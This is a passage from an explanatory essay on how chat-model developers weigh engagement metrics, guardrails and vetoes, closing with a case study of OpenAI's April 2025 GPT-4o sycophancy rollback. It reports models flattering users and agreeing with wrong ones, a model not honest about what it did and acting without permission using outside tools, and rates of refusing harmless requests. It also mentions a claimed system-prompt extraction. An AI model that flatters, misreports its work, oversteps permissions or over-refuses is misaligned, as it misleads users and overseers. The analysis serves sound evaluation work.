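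People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. A developer that measured success in minutes would have rated the voice 42% higher, though part of the gap may be because listening takes longer than reading.

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, socialized less, and used it in more problematic ways. The analysis adjusted for people's starting scores, but the trial didn't randomly assign how long they used the chatbot. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more. Most people also did little more than the required five minutes, so the trial can't show much about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

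For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the voice affected how long people talked, and adjusting for something that happens after random assignment can make the groups unequal again. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused both changes.

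*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a smaller trial that did include an alternative activity. Researchers assigned people to either chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play word games for three weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the two groups, 183 people in total, showed no overall difference in social health, loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial doesn't rule out smaller benefits or harms. Effects may also differ between people. Those who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported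 larger effects on their human relationships.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trials for the company's decision about B's tone, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five variants, whose tone ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one variant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,500 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

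In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people tired a little of the relationship-seeking variants and grew to like the cold ones more. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between the two kinds at any stage.

Users of the relationship-seeking variants showed more attachment, reporting more sadness when conversations ended. The gap widened over the month, although most of the increase came in the last week, when users were about to lose access. Meanwhile, they came to feel less understood by the model. Four weeks of use produced no detectable benefit to psychosocial health.

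Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking something and wanting more of it. Ratings measure liking, but return visits may measure only wanting. If B's warmth has the same effect, its first-week ratings will overstate how much people will enjoy it a month later, and a steady return rate could hide the decline. In the trials, though, moderately warm variants appealed to people more than the cold ones or the warmest, so the results are not a reason to make B as cold as possible.

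### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge a practical benefit, even in work they know well. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how the programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Listing the tasks first prevented them from redefining a task after they knew the result of the draw.

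The programmers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still believed AI had made them faster. If the maker of their coding tool had asked how much time it saved them, they would have answered sincerely but been badly wrong.

They may still have been right to use it, since somebody may reasonably prefer a slower method that takes less concentration. But a developer that wants to claim its tool saves time has to measure how long tasks take.

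The 19% figure is a poor guide to current tools, and METR's February 2026 follow-up doesn't establish whether AI was speeding programmers up or slowing them down by then. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the follow-up found a much weaker effect among newly recruited programmers than among the original ones. METR called this "very weak evidence" and warned of selection effects. Programmers who rely heavily on AI might refuse to join a trial that forbids it on some tasks, or might withhold the tasks best suited to AI. Either would make the trial understate AI's benefit.

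Other researchers have run into similar problems. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. Models sometimes changed during a trial, people in the control group could easily use AI anyway, and participants differed widely in how well they used it. One interviewee said that readers often confuse how well people perform with AI now with how well they would perform after several years of practice. Using the same model version throughout a trial solves only the first of these problems.

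A model can also cause problems for people whose reactions its developer never sees. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 programmers. Individual programmers' gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per programmer and the number of incidents per proposed change all grew several times faster. Faros didn't randomly assign AI to anyone, so other changes at these companies may be partly responsible. Still, a tool's maker would record a success if a programmer kept an edit that took a colleague an afternoon to deal with.

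### Testing a short-term measure against later results

Companies can't wait six months for the result of every test, so they need early measures that predict later benefits. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in an update that made the model overly supportive. A developer can check an early measure against past experiments, much as Schultzberg checks whether automatic scores have predicted live results.

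A hypothetical tutoring company has run 40 A/B tests and later obtained the exam results of the students in both groups of each test. It wants to know whether the share of students who return in the first week predicts exam marks. For each test, it calculates how much the new version raised the return rate and how much it raised marks. It then checks whether the tests with larger gains in return rate also had larger gains in marks.

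Comparing individual students instead would not show whether a version that makes students return more often also improves their marks. Students who return often may get better marks because they are hard-working, and a version that makes a lazy student return won't necessarily make that student work harder.

Even comparing gains across tests can mislead, because the gains in return rate and marks are measured on the same students. By chance, one group will contain slightly more hard-working students, which raises both its return rate and its marks. If the correlation between return and marks is 0.5 among individual students, then 40 tests of changes that did nothing would still show a correlation of about 0.5 between the two gains. The company can avoid this by randomly splitting the students in each test into two halves and measuring the gain in return rate in one half and the gain in marks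 in the other, so the same chance imbalance can't affect both. Noise in the return gains will still make the relationship look weaker than it is, especially in small tests.

As with automatic scores, a relationship learned from past tests may not hold for a new kind of change. If the 40 tests all involved clearer explanations, students probably returned because they were learning. If the engineers then build a version that does the homework for them, and students return even more often but learn less, the return rate will predict higher marks even though marks will fall. To look for this weakness, the company can group past tests by type of change and try to predict the results of each type using only the other types.

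Medicine has a well-known example of such a reversal. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave survivors drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, tested this treatment in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, and found that two of the drugs increased deaths. Of the 755 patients who took either drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

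Rewarding a model for return visits can also make those visits stop reflecting what is good for users. The model can find ways to bring people back that no past version used, just as Wen's models learned to win approval without becoming more accurate.

The later outcome needs to be chosen as carefully as the early measure. Many companies would use six-month retention because they already record it. But a product that makes people dependent would also keep them for six months, so an early measure could predict retention perfectly without showing whether users were better off.

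The company with versions A and B has too few past tests for any of this, so it starts collecting outcomes now. It invites 10,000 randomly chosen users from each group to say, two weeks after they entered the test, whether they acted on something the assistant told them and how it turned out. Random invitations reach more than just the users who like to click, but people can still ignore them. If 36% of the invited B users reply and only 30% of the invited A users do, the extra replies may come from people who especially like B. Two weeks is also too short for the results of a career change or an investment to show.

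### The case for counting return visits

Engagement can still be a useful measure, because people who return have usually tried the last answer. They know whether the recipe worked or the landlord replied to the letter, while an evaluator who reads the same answer for six minutes has to guess. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, repeated use also corrected a first impression, as people came to like the colder variants more. This supports measuring engagement over a longer period rather than ignoring it.

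Companies that set engagement aside often replace it with their own idea of what users ought to want, which can be paternalistic. Over 15 versions of Meta's characters, Nie and colleagues reduced refusals of harmless requests from over 20% to under 5% on prompts from users, and preachy replies also became less common. Meta's evaluators looked for false refusals directly, so engagement data alone didn't produce the improvement. But a company that trusted only its own caution could have mistaken those refusals for good behaviour. An adult who enjoys an hour of role-play with a chatbot doesn't need to show a measurable gain in wellbeing to justify it, any more than a reader of detective novels does. The Replika trial gives no evidence of average harm from three weeks of companionship.

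The argument that people return because the model helps them is strongest when they soon find out how good the help was, suffer from its mistakes themselves and can easily leave. A cook who gets three bad recipes will go elsewhere, but someone who asks about a pension may not discover a mistake for twenty years. The programmers in METR's study misjudged their own speed even on tasks they had just finished. Returning is even weaker evidence when people keep coming back but enjoy it less.

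The company therefore reports weekly return separately for users who mostly ask for things they can check within days, such as recipes, spreadsheet formulas and travel plans, and users who mostly ask about health, money and relationships. The company groups them by what they asked in the month before the test, because B's warmer tone might encourage more of them to bring up personal problems.

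## Deciding on a release when the measurements disagree

The company now has its full results for version B, and they conflict. As before, all the numbers are invented.

| Measure | A | B | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparisons won (3,000 comparisons) | 47% | 53% | B's share is 51% to 55% |
| Weekly return (150,000 users per version) | 40.0% | 40.5% | +0.5 points (0.2 to 0.8) |
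| Answers with a factual error (5,000 checked per version) | 6.0% | 6.8% | +0.8 points (−0.2 to 1.8) |
| Agreement with users who are wrong (400 disputes) | 30% | 39% | +9 points (5 to 13) |
| Comparisons won among evaluators aged 55 and over (600 comparisons) | 56% | 44% | B's share is 40% to 48% |

B is more popular overall and brings more people back. It also agrees more often with users who are wrong, may make more factual errors, and does badly with older people, as some models did in HUMAINE. Whether the company should release B depends on how it combines these results, and four common kinds of rule each lead to a different decision.

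### A single weighted score

One rule gives each measure a weight, multiplies each change by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose the company counts a percentage point of weekly return as +10, a point of win rate as +1, a point of factual errors as −4 and a point of agreement with users who are wrong as −0.5. B's score is

(10 × 0.5) + (1 × 3) − (4 × 0.8) − (0.5 × 9) = 0.3

The score is above zero, so the company releases B. If the last weight were −0.6 instead of −0.5, the score would be −0.6 and the company would keep A. Nobody at the company could justify choosing one weight over the other.

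The score is also subject to sampling error. If the errors in the four measures are independent, the margin around the score is ±5.5, so 0.3 is practically indistinguishable from zero even if everyone accepts the weights.

A company that relies on a plain win rate is using weights it didn't choose, because each kind of prompt counts in proportion to its share of the test. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in a set of 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 concerned programming and software development. That mix suits someone choosing a coding assistant better than someone choosing a homework helper. The researchers built a tool that lets people set their own weights for different kinds of prompt and see how the ranking changes. They tried it with ten practitioners. Arena's agent index also depends on a choice of weights, since it counts four signals equally.

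### Where the weights come from

*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) applies weighted scores to changes in Amazon's supply chain. The method calculates the expected loss from launching a change and from withdrawing it, then picks the option with the smaller loss. In one real experiment, the change made both measures worse, so no reasonable weights favoured launching it. In another, launching was right if Amazon would invest at least 100 units for each unit of improvement in customer experience. If it would invest less, the decision depended on how highly it valued that experience.

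They describe three sources of weights, each with a drawback. Managers can state what they think a gain is worth, but different managers will give different answers, and the calculation won't resolve the disagreement.

The company can also infer weights from its past decisions. Suppose it once released a version that raised weekly return by 0.4 points and factual errors by 1.5 points. That release was justified only if a one-point rise in errors is less bad than losing about 0.27 points of return. Suppose it also rejected a version that raised return by 0.6 points and errors by 1 point, which implies that a one-point rise in errors is worse than losing 0.6 points of return. No weight fits both decisions. Even if the company found consistent weights, using them would repeat any mistakes in the decisions they came from.

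The last source is a statistical model that predicts what one measure is worth in terms of another, such as how much revenue faster delivery will bring. Ng and Imbens consider this more objective, but often nobody can check whether the predictions are accurate. For a chat assistant, such a model could also leave out harm to users. The company could estimate what a factual error costs it from the number of users who leave afterward, but a user who never discovers that a dose was wrong may keep coming back, so the model would show no loss from that error.

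The best weights also depend on the size of the test. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) considers a developer that combines a quick proxy metric with the outcome it cares about, its "north star". In a small test, the north star may be too noisy to be very useful, so the proxy deserves more weight. As the test grows, the developer should rely less on the proxy, so weights that suit a test on 10,000 users may be wrong for one on 300,000.

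Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give practical reasons why Spotify doesn't rely on a single combined measure. Designing one takes long research and strong agreement within the organization, and experimenters may struggle to interpret the result. B's engineers likewise couldn't work out what to fix from a score of 0.3.

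### One main metric with guardrails

The company can avoid most of these exchange rates by choosing one main metric that B has to improve and several guardrail metrics that B must not worsen by more than a set margin. Its main metric is weekly return, and its guardrails are factual errors, dangerous answers, reply time, crashes and complaints to customer support.

For factual errors, the company sets the margin at 1 percentage point and uses a non-inferiority test, which B passes only if its whole confidence interval is below that margin. B's interval runs from −0.2 to 1.8, so B fails. The company can't rule out that B is unacceptably inaccurate, though the test hasn't shown that it is.

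Many experimenters use a weaker check and approve a change if its interval includes zero, meaning that they found no statistically significant harm. B would pass. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, explain that this is a bad rule because a team could get a risky version approved by collecting less data. If the company had checked only 500 answers from each version and found the same error rates, the interval would have run from −2.2 to 3.8, and B would have passed. With 20,000 answers from each, it would have run from 0.3 to 1.3, and B would have failed.

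Alcain's team at Meta says experimenters often abandon non-inferiority tests because the tests need such large samples. In the running example, the company would have to check about 8,900 answers from each version to give a version exactly as accurate as A an 80% chance of passing. With 5,000 answers from each, the chance would be about 56%.

Their alternative is to calculate the expected harm:

expected harm = chance that B is worse × average size of the harm if it is worse

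Assuming no earlier knowledge about B, the 5,000 checks imply a 95% chance that B makes more errors. If it does, the average increase is 0.85 points, so the expected harm is 0.81 points. With only 500 checks and the same error rates, the chance of harm would fall to 70%, but the average increase if B is worse would rise to 1.57 points because much larger increases would be plausible. The expected harm would then be 1.10 points, so collecting less data no longer makes approval easier.

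Alcain and colleagues compared this measure with the decisions of an expert committee on 17 past experiments at Meta. The committee had launched 14 changes and blocked three, and a limit of 1% expected harm reproduced every decision. When the researchers predicted each decision from the other 16 experiments, they got all 14 launches right but only two of the three blocks. A limit on the chance of harm did equally well, so we can't tell from these cases which measure is better. The experiments also tested changes meant to have no effect on users, such as moving code to a new system, which are much simpler to judge than a new language model.

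### Several guardrails at once

Each guardrail is another chance for a good version to fail. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as A on all five guardrails, the guardrails are independent, and each test has 80% power to confirm that the candidate is within the margin. The chance that it passes all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The company would therefore block two out of three candidates that had nothing wrong with them. With ten guardrails, the chance of passing them all is below 11%. Real guardrails often overlap, since a version that crashes more will also cause more complaints, so the chance of passing them all is somewhat higher.

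Adding guardrails doesn't make a harmful version more likely to be released, because the version has to pass every test. The significance level for each guardrail can therefore stay the same, but each test needs more power.

Spotify builds this correction into its published rule. As Schultzberg and colleagues describe it, Spotify's system recommends releasing a change only if all four of these conditions hold:

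1. At least one success metric is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
3. No success, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse.
4. No check on the quality of the experiment has failed, such as the check for uneven group sizes.

In one example, Spotify wants people to play more music. It uses minutes of podcasts played as a guardrail, so that music doesn't grow at the expense of podcasts, and monitors the share of users whose app crashes.

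The third condition catches harms smaller than the margin. If the interval for B's rise in errors ran from 0.2 to 0.8 points, B would pass the non-inferiority test but still be significantly worse than A. That warning is useful, but in a very large test the condition could block a version over a difference too small for anyone to notice.

Spotify divides the permitted risk of a wrong decision among the tests. With one main metric, five guardrails and a target of 80% power for the whole decision, the first two conditions require 96.7% power in each test. If the last two conditions together have a 5% risk of a false alarm, each test needs 97.4% power, which takes about twice as much data as 80% power.

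B meets the first condition but not the second, so the company can't release it yet. Checking more answers may not help. If B's true rise in errors is 0.8 points, confirming that it is below 1 point would take about 235,000 checked answers per version. Making B more accurate would probably be cheaper.

Sycophancy doesn't affect this decision because the company didn't make it a guardrail. If B had been slightly more accurate, the company would have approved it under the same rule.

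### A veto for named behaviours

A veto blocks any version that shows a particular behaviour too often, whatever its other results. Ng and Imbens point out that a weighted score can work like a veto if one measure has a very large weight. But a written veto is easier to understand and harder to change quietly once someone wants the release to go ahead.

OpenAI adopted a policy like this for its models' general behaviour in 2025. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, the company promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, as other safety risks can.

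In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. In a weighted score, the gains in capability could have offset both faults.

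Suppose the company vetoes any version whose rate of agreeing with users who are wrong is at least 3 points higher than A's. B's rate is 9 points higher, and the lower end of the interval for that difference is 5 points, so the company rejects B. Collecting more data is very unlikely to change this.

If the company compared each version only with the one before it, agreement with users who are wrong could grow slowly. Five releases that each added 2.9 points would all pass, but together they would raise the rate from 30% to 44.5%. The company therefore also needs a fixed ceiling, perhaps 35%. A ceiling of 25% might be desirable, but it would imply that version A should be withdrawn too.

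Vetoes can also block good versions by accident. If the company tests ten independent behaviours, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless version has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Repeating a failed test on new prompts helps if the company sets the number of repeats in advance.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A guardrail or veto needs a numerical threshold, and setting it is sometimes a moral choice. In 2023, Anthropic asked what numerical value would show that a model was "sufficiently helpful and harmless" but did not answer the question.

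Suppose the engineers build a cautious and a permissive variant of B, which differ only in how they handle medical questions. Users ask 100,000 such questions a week. The cautious variant refuses 8,000 harmless questions and gives 10 dangerous answers. The permissive one refuses 2,000 and gives 30. The permissive variant therefore answers 6,000 more harmless questions a week but gives 20 more dangerous answers, a ratio of 300 to 1.

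A larger test could show that the true ratio is 280 or 320, but the company would still have to decide whether that many useful answers justify one dangerous one. The people who benefit are mostly different from the people who are harmed, so the company can't justify the choice by asking whether a typical user would prefer the permissive variant.

Learning what people do after a refusal can still narrow the disagreement. The cautious variant's refusals do little harm if most of the people it turns away find a good answer on a hospital's website within a minute, but they are dangerous too if those people give up and take the wrong medicine. The engineers may also be able to build a variant that does better on both counts, for example by answering the question and adding the warning that the permissive variant left out. Once they run out of such improvements, somebody has to decide what risk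 to accept.

### When majority preference runs in a circle

The company might hope to avoid these judgements by letting users vote. That works when there are only two versions, but it can fail with three. Suppose the engineers add version C, which has B's newer training data but gives short answers in a neutral tone. Three groups of users rank the versions as follows:

| Group | Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
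|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40% | B | A | C |
| Programmers | 35% | C | B | A |
| Older users | 25% | A | C | B |

Students and programmers prefer B to A, so B wins that vote with 75%. Students and older users prefer A to C, so A wins with 65%. Programmers and older users prefer C to B, so C wins with 60%. Each group has a sensible ranking, but the majority prefers B to A, A to C and C to B.

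If the company compares two versions and then tests the winner against the third, the third version always wins, so the order of the tests decides the result. C wins if the first test is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is A against C.

Averaging each version's win rates gives 57.5% for B, 47.5% for C and 45% for A, so B comes first. But 60% of users prefer C to B. If the company withdrew A, C would come first, even though nobody had changed their mind about B or C.

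In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem covers rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
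- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The average win rate breaks the second condition, since removing A reversed the order of B and C.

The company may still be able to learn what its users want despite Arrow's theorem. The theorem applies only to choices among three or more versions, and many sets of preferences over three versions produce no circle. It also covers only rules based on rankings. If the company knew that older users strongly disliked B while programmers barely preferred C to B, it could use that information, although people's statements about strength of preference are hard to compare.

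### Maximal lotteries

Another way to handle a circle is to give each version a probability instead of a rank. In a maximal lottery, a version drawn with these probabilities wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any single version. In the example, the probabilities are 50% for C, 30% for B and 20% for A.

The calculation uses the winning margins. B beats A by 75% to 25%, a margin of 50 points. A beats C by 30 points, and C beats B by 20. In a three-way circle, each version's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 20%, B gets 30% and C gets 50%. We can check this result against A. C is chosen half the time and loses to A by 30 points, which contributes an average loss of 15 points. B is chosen 30% of the time and beats A by 50 points, which contributes an average gain of 15 points, so the two cancel out.

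Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) list several advantages of the method in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. A version that beats all the others gets a probability of 100%. If a developer adds an exact copy of a version, the copies share its probability and the other versions keep theirs, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model adding a copy can change the ranking.

The researchers also found that maximal lotteries can change sharply when the mix of users changes slightly. In the running example, if students made up 48% of users, programmers 30% and older users 22%, C would have a probability of 56%. If students grew to 51%, they would be a majority, so B's probability would be 100% and C's would be zero.

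Khalaf's team therefore proposes robust lotteries, which make the worst result as good as possible across a range of plausible user mixes. They tested these lotteries on Arena votes grouped by prompt language. The ordinary lottery gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best overall but noticeably less well in some languages. The robust lottery with the widest range of mixes divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, the robust lotteries raised the lowest group's win rate and slightly lowered the highest. HUMAINE data, grouped by ethnicity, showed the same pattern.

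A lottery is more useful for deciding which versions to keep than for assigning a version to each user. Random assignment would give many older users B, their last choice. In the example, all three versions have a positive probability, so the company has some reason to offer all three and let people choose.

### Different versions for different users

OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

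The company's simplest option is to give A to people aged 55 and over and B to everyone else, but this would gain very little. Measured against giving everyone A, giving everyone B has a win rate of 53%, and splitting by age raises it to about 54%. Evaluators aged 55 and over still chose B in 44% of comparisons, so many older users would get the version they like less. Letting users choose a version avoids guessing their preference from their age.

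Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much a developer could gain by knowing each user's tastes. They simulated users from Arena votes and used ten models' answers to thousands of prompts. They then compared ways of choosing among those answers with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on average. Choosing the answer that would suit the average user won 54% of the time, compared with 65% for choosing the answer that suited the particular user and 60% when the system had to learn that user's tastes from 40 earlier choices.

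Keeping one model and telling it what the user likes worked about as well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given short instructions, such as a preference for concise answers or tables, its answers beat its usual ones 68% of the time on a smaller set of prompts. About 42% of the improvement over a fresh answer without instructions came from links, which the researchers counted as valuable to users who like links, whether or not the links worked. No real users judged the personalized answers, so the actual gain could be smaller.

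This suggests that the company may need only settings for length and tone, not separate models. Every additional model needs its own safety tests, and dividing users among several versions leaves fewer for each A/B test.

Personalization also has a risk that win rates don't show. Fradkin's team estimated that 16% of users gave no weight to accuracy when choosing an answer. The system that matched models to each user's tastes also picked models with lower benchmark scores, averaging 63 compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system that gave people whatever they preferred could send less accurate answers to the users least likely to notice, and flattery to the users who most enjoy it. B would be just as sycophantic if the company offered it only to people who choose it. The company can let users choose the length and tone of their answers, but it should apply the same standards of accuracy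 and honesty to everyone.

### Who decides, and when

The company would release B under the weighted score, delay it under the guardrails, reject it under the veto, and give it to some users under separate versions. If the company chose its rule after seeing these results, anyone with a preferred outcome could find a rule to support it. It should write down its margins and vetoes, as well as its measures, before testing begins. Schultzberg and colleagues add that a shared rule stops teams from holding themselves to different standards.

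The order of the tests matters too. The company already knew about B's sycophancy when it began the live test. If it had written its veto earlier, B would have failed before 150,000 people used it for up to three weeks.

A company with a long record of experiments can use it to test its decision rules. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) did this with 123 past A/B tests at Netflix. For each rule, they estimated how much Netflix would have gained on its main long-term metric by using that rule every time. To avoid counting lucky wins as real gains, they picked the winner of each test using data from some of the users and measured its gain on the rest. They estimated that a new rule would increase the total gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

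This method needs a main metric that everyone accepts. Judged by retention, a rule that ignored sycophancy might come out ahead.

Alcain and colleagues recommend that a central board, rather than each team, set the limits on acceptable harm. A board can also watch for teams that keep submitting slightly different versions until one passes by luck. At the invented company, the head of product decides whether to release a version that has passed every test. The head of safety, whose pay doesn't depend on growth, can block a release but can't order one. B's engineers present the evidence but have no vote.

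Written criteria can't cover everything. Nobody had listed older users' dislike of B as a reason to stop, and an experienced tester may sense a problem that no metric measures. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers had doubts of this kind about a GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

The company therefore lets a tester's concern delay a release for a week, but doesn't let enthusiasm overrule a failed test. During that week, the tester writes down the conversations that caused the concern, and engineers look for more examples. If they find a pattern, they turn it into a new test. If they don't, the head of product decides and records the reason. This will sometimes make users wait a week for a better version, but that does much less harm than releasing a harmful version to a million people.

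Under these rules, the company keeps version A. Its engineers retrain B on examples in which the best answer contradicts the user, correct its most common factual errors and add a setting for shorter answers. They then test the revised version on 800 new disputes, in half of which the user is right.

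## A release that passed its tests and was withdrawn: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI faced a choice much like the one about version B: whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, despite conflicting test results. OpenAI published its own account on 29 April and 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times that November, gave a second account, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

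### What changed in training

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But clicks can also favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

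An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the click signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher if clicks count for 20% of the total (0.74 to 0.66), but the flattering one scores higher if they count for 40% (0.72 to 0.68). The two answers tie when clicks count for a third, so a modest change in weights can reverse what the model learns.

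Training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A system message, or system prompt, contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted the instructions, which told the model to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't list the launch instructions among the causes, although the company's first emergency fix was to change them.

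### What the tests found

Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in A/B tests, and users most liked a version known internally as HH. Training had already rewarded the model for pleasing users, and choosing the version they liked most selected for the same behavior again.

OpenAI says its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The hands-on testers were the remaining check for sycophancy, and the two accounts differ most about what those testers said.

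| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees |
| Expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy | The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
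| Reason for launching | Positive signals from users, set against subjective doubts | Performance metrics won out over the team's impressions |
| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | A late-March version called GG, which was also sycophantic |

If the newspaper's sources are right, the responsible team had identified the fault before launch, and "slightly off" understates the warning. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test finding.

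### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". But The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on Saturday that Altman had also admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery.

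Users soon posted examples. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law cites a more serious reported case, in which ChatGPT praised a user who described stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery and started a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April post in which Altman said that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow.

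The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly despite the backlash. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and OpenAI's post-mortem gives no figures for approval or return visits after the launch, so the average user may still have preferred HH. If so, OpenAI withdrew the update because people reported that something was wrong with the conversations, which is the same kind of evidence it had set aside before launch.

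The rollback also didn't end the sycophancy. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG, the March update, was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The reporting isn't enough to show how many would have had a crisis anyway. But HH was the default for only a few days, and the reporting describes harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, so HH alone can't explain them.

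### Which step failed

OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and its A/B tests counted the same clicks. A good result therefore partly showed that training had worked as intended, and was not independent evidence that the answers were better. A larger A/B test would not have fixed this. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the signals to measure sycophancy in enough detail.

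OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse. The company had already written in its Model Spec that the model should not be sycophantic, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Such a test could have measured the behavior that made testers uneasy. It might not have stopped the launch, though, because OpenAI was then using its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A test that only compared HH with GG could also have understated the problem, since GG was sycophantic too.

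OpenAI gave its expert testers too little weight in this case, but one case isn't enough to determine the right weight. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they object to half of all proposed updates, always following their advice would block many good ones.

**The rule for conflicts** is where OpenAI could have avoided the mistake with the information it already had. It treated the good A/B result as a reason to discount the testers' doubts, but users tend to like sycophantic answers, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well in that test. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the testers' comments put the chance that an update is sycophantic at 30%. Sycophantic updates do well in A/B tests 90% of the time and other updates 70% of the time. After a good A/B result, the chance that the update is sycophantic is

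(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.36

The good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried. To address the testers' concerns, the company needed a test on which a sycophantic model would do badly. Spending a few days scoring the model's replies to bad plans might have been enough.

### The promised reforms

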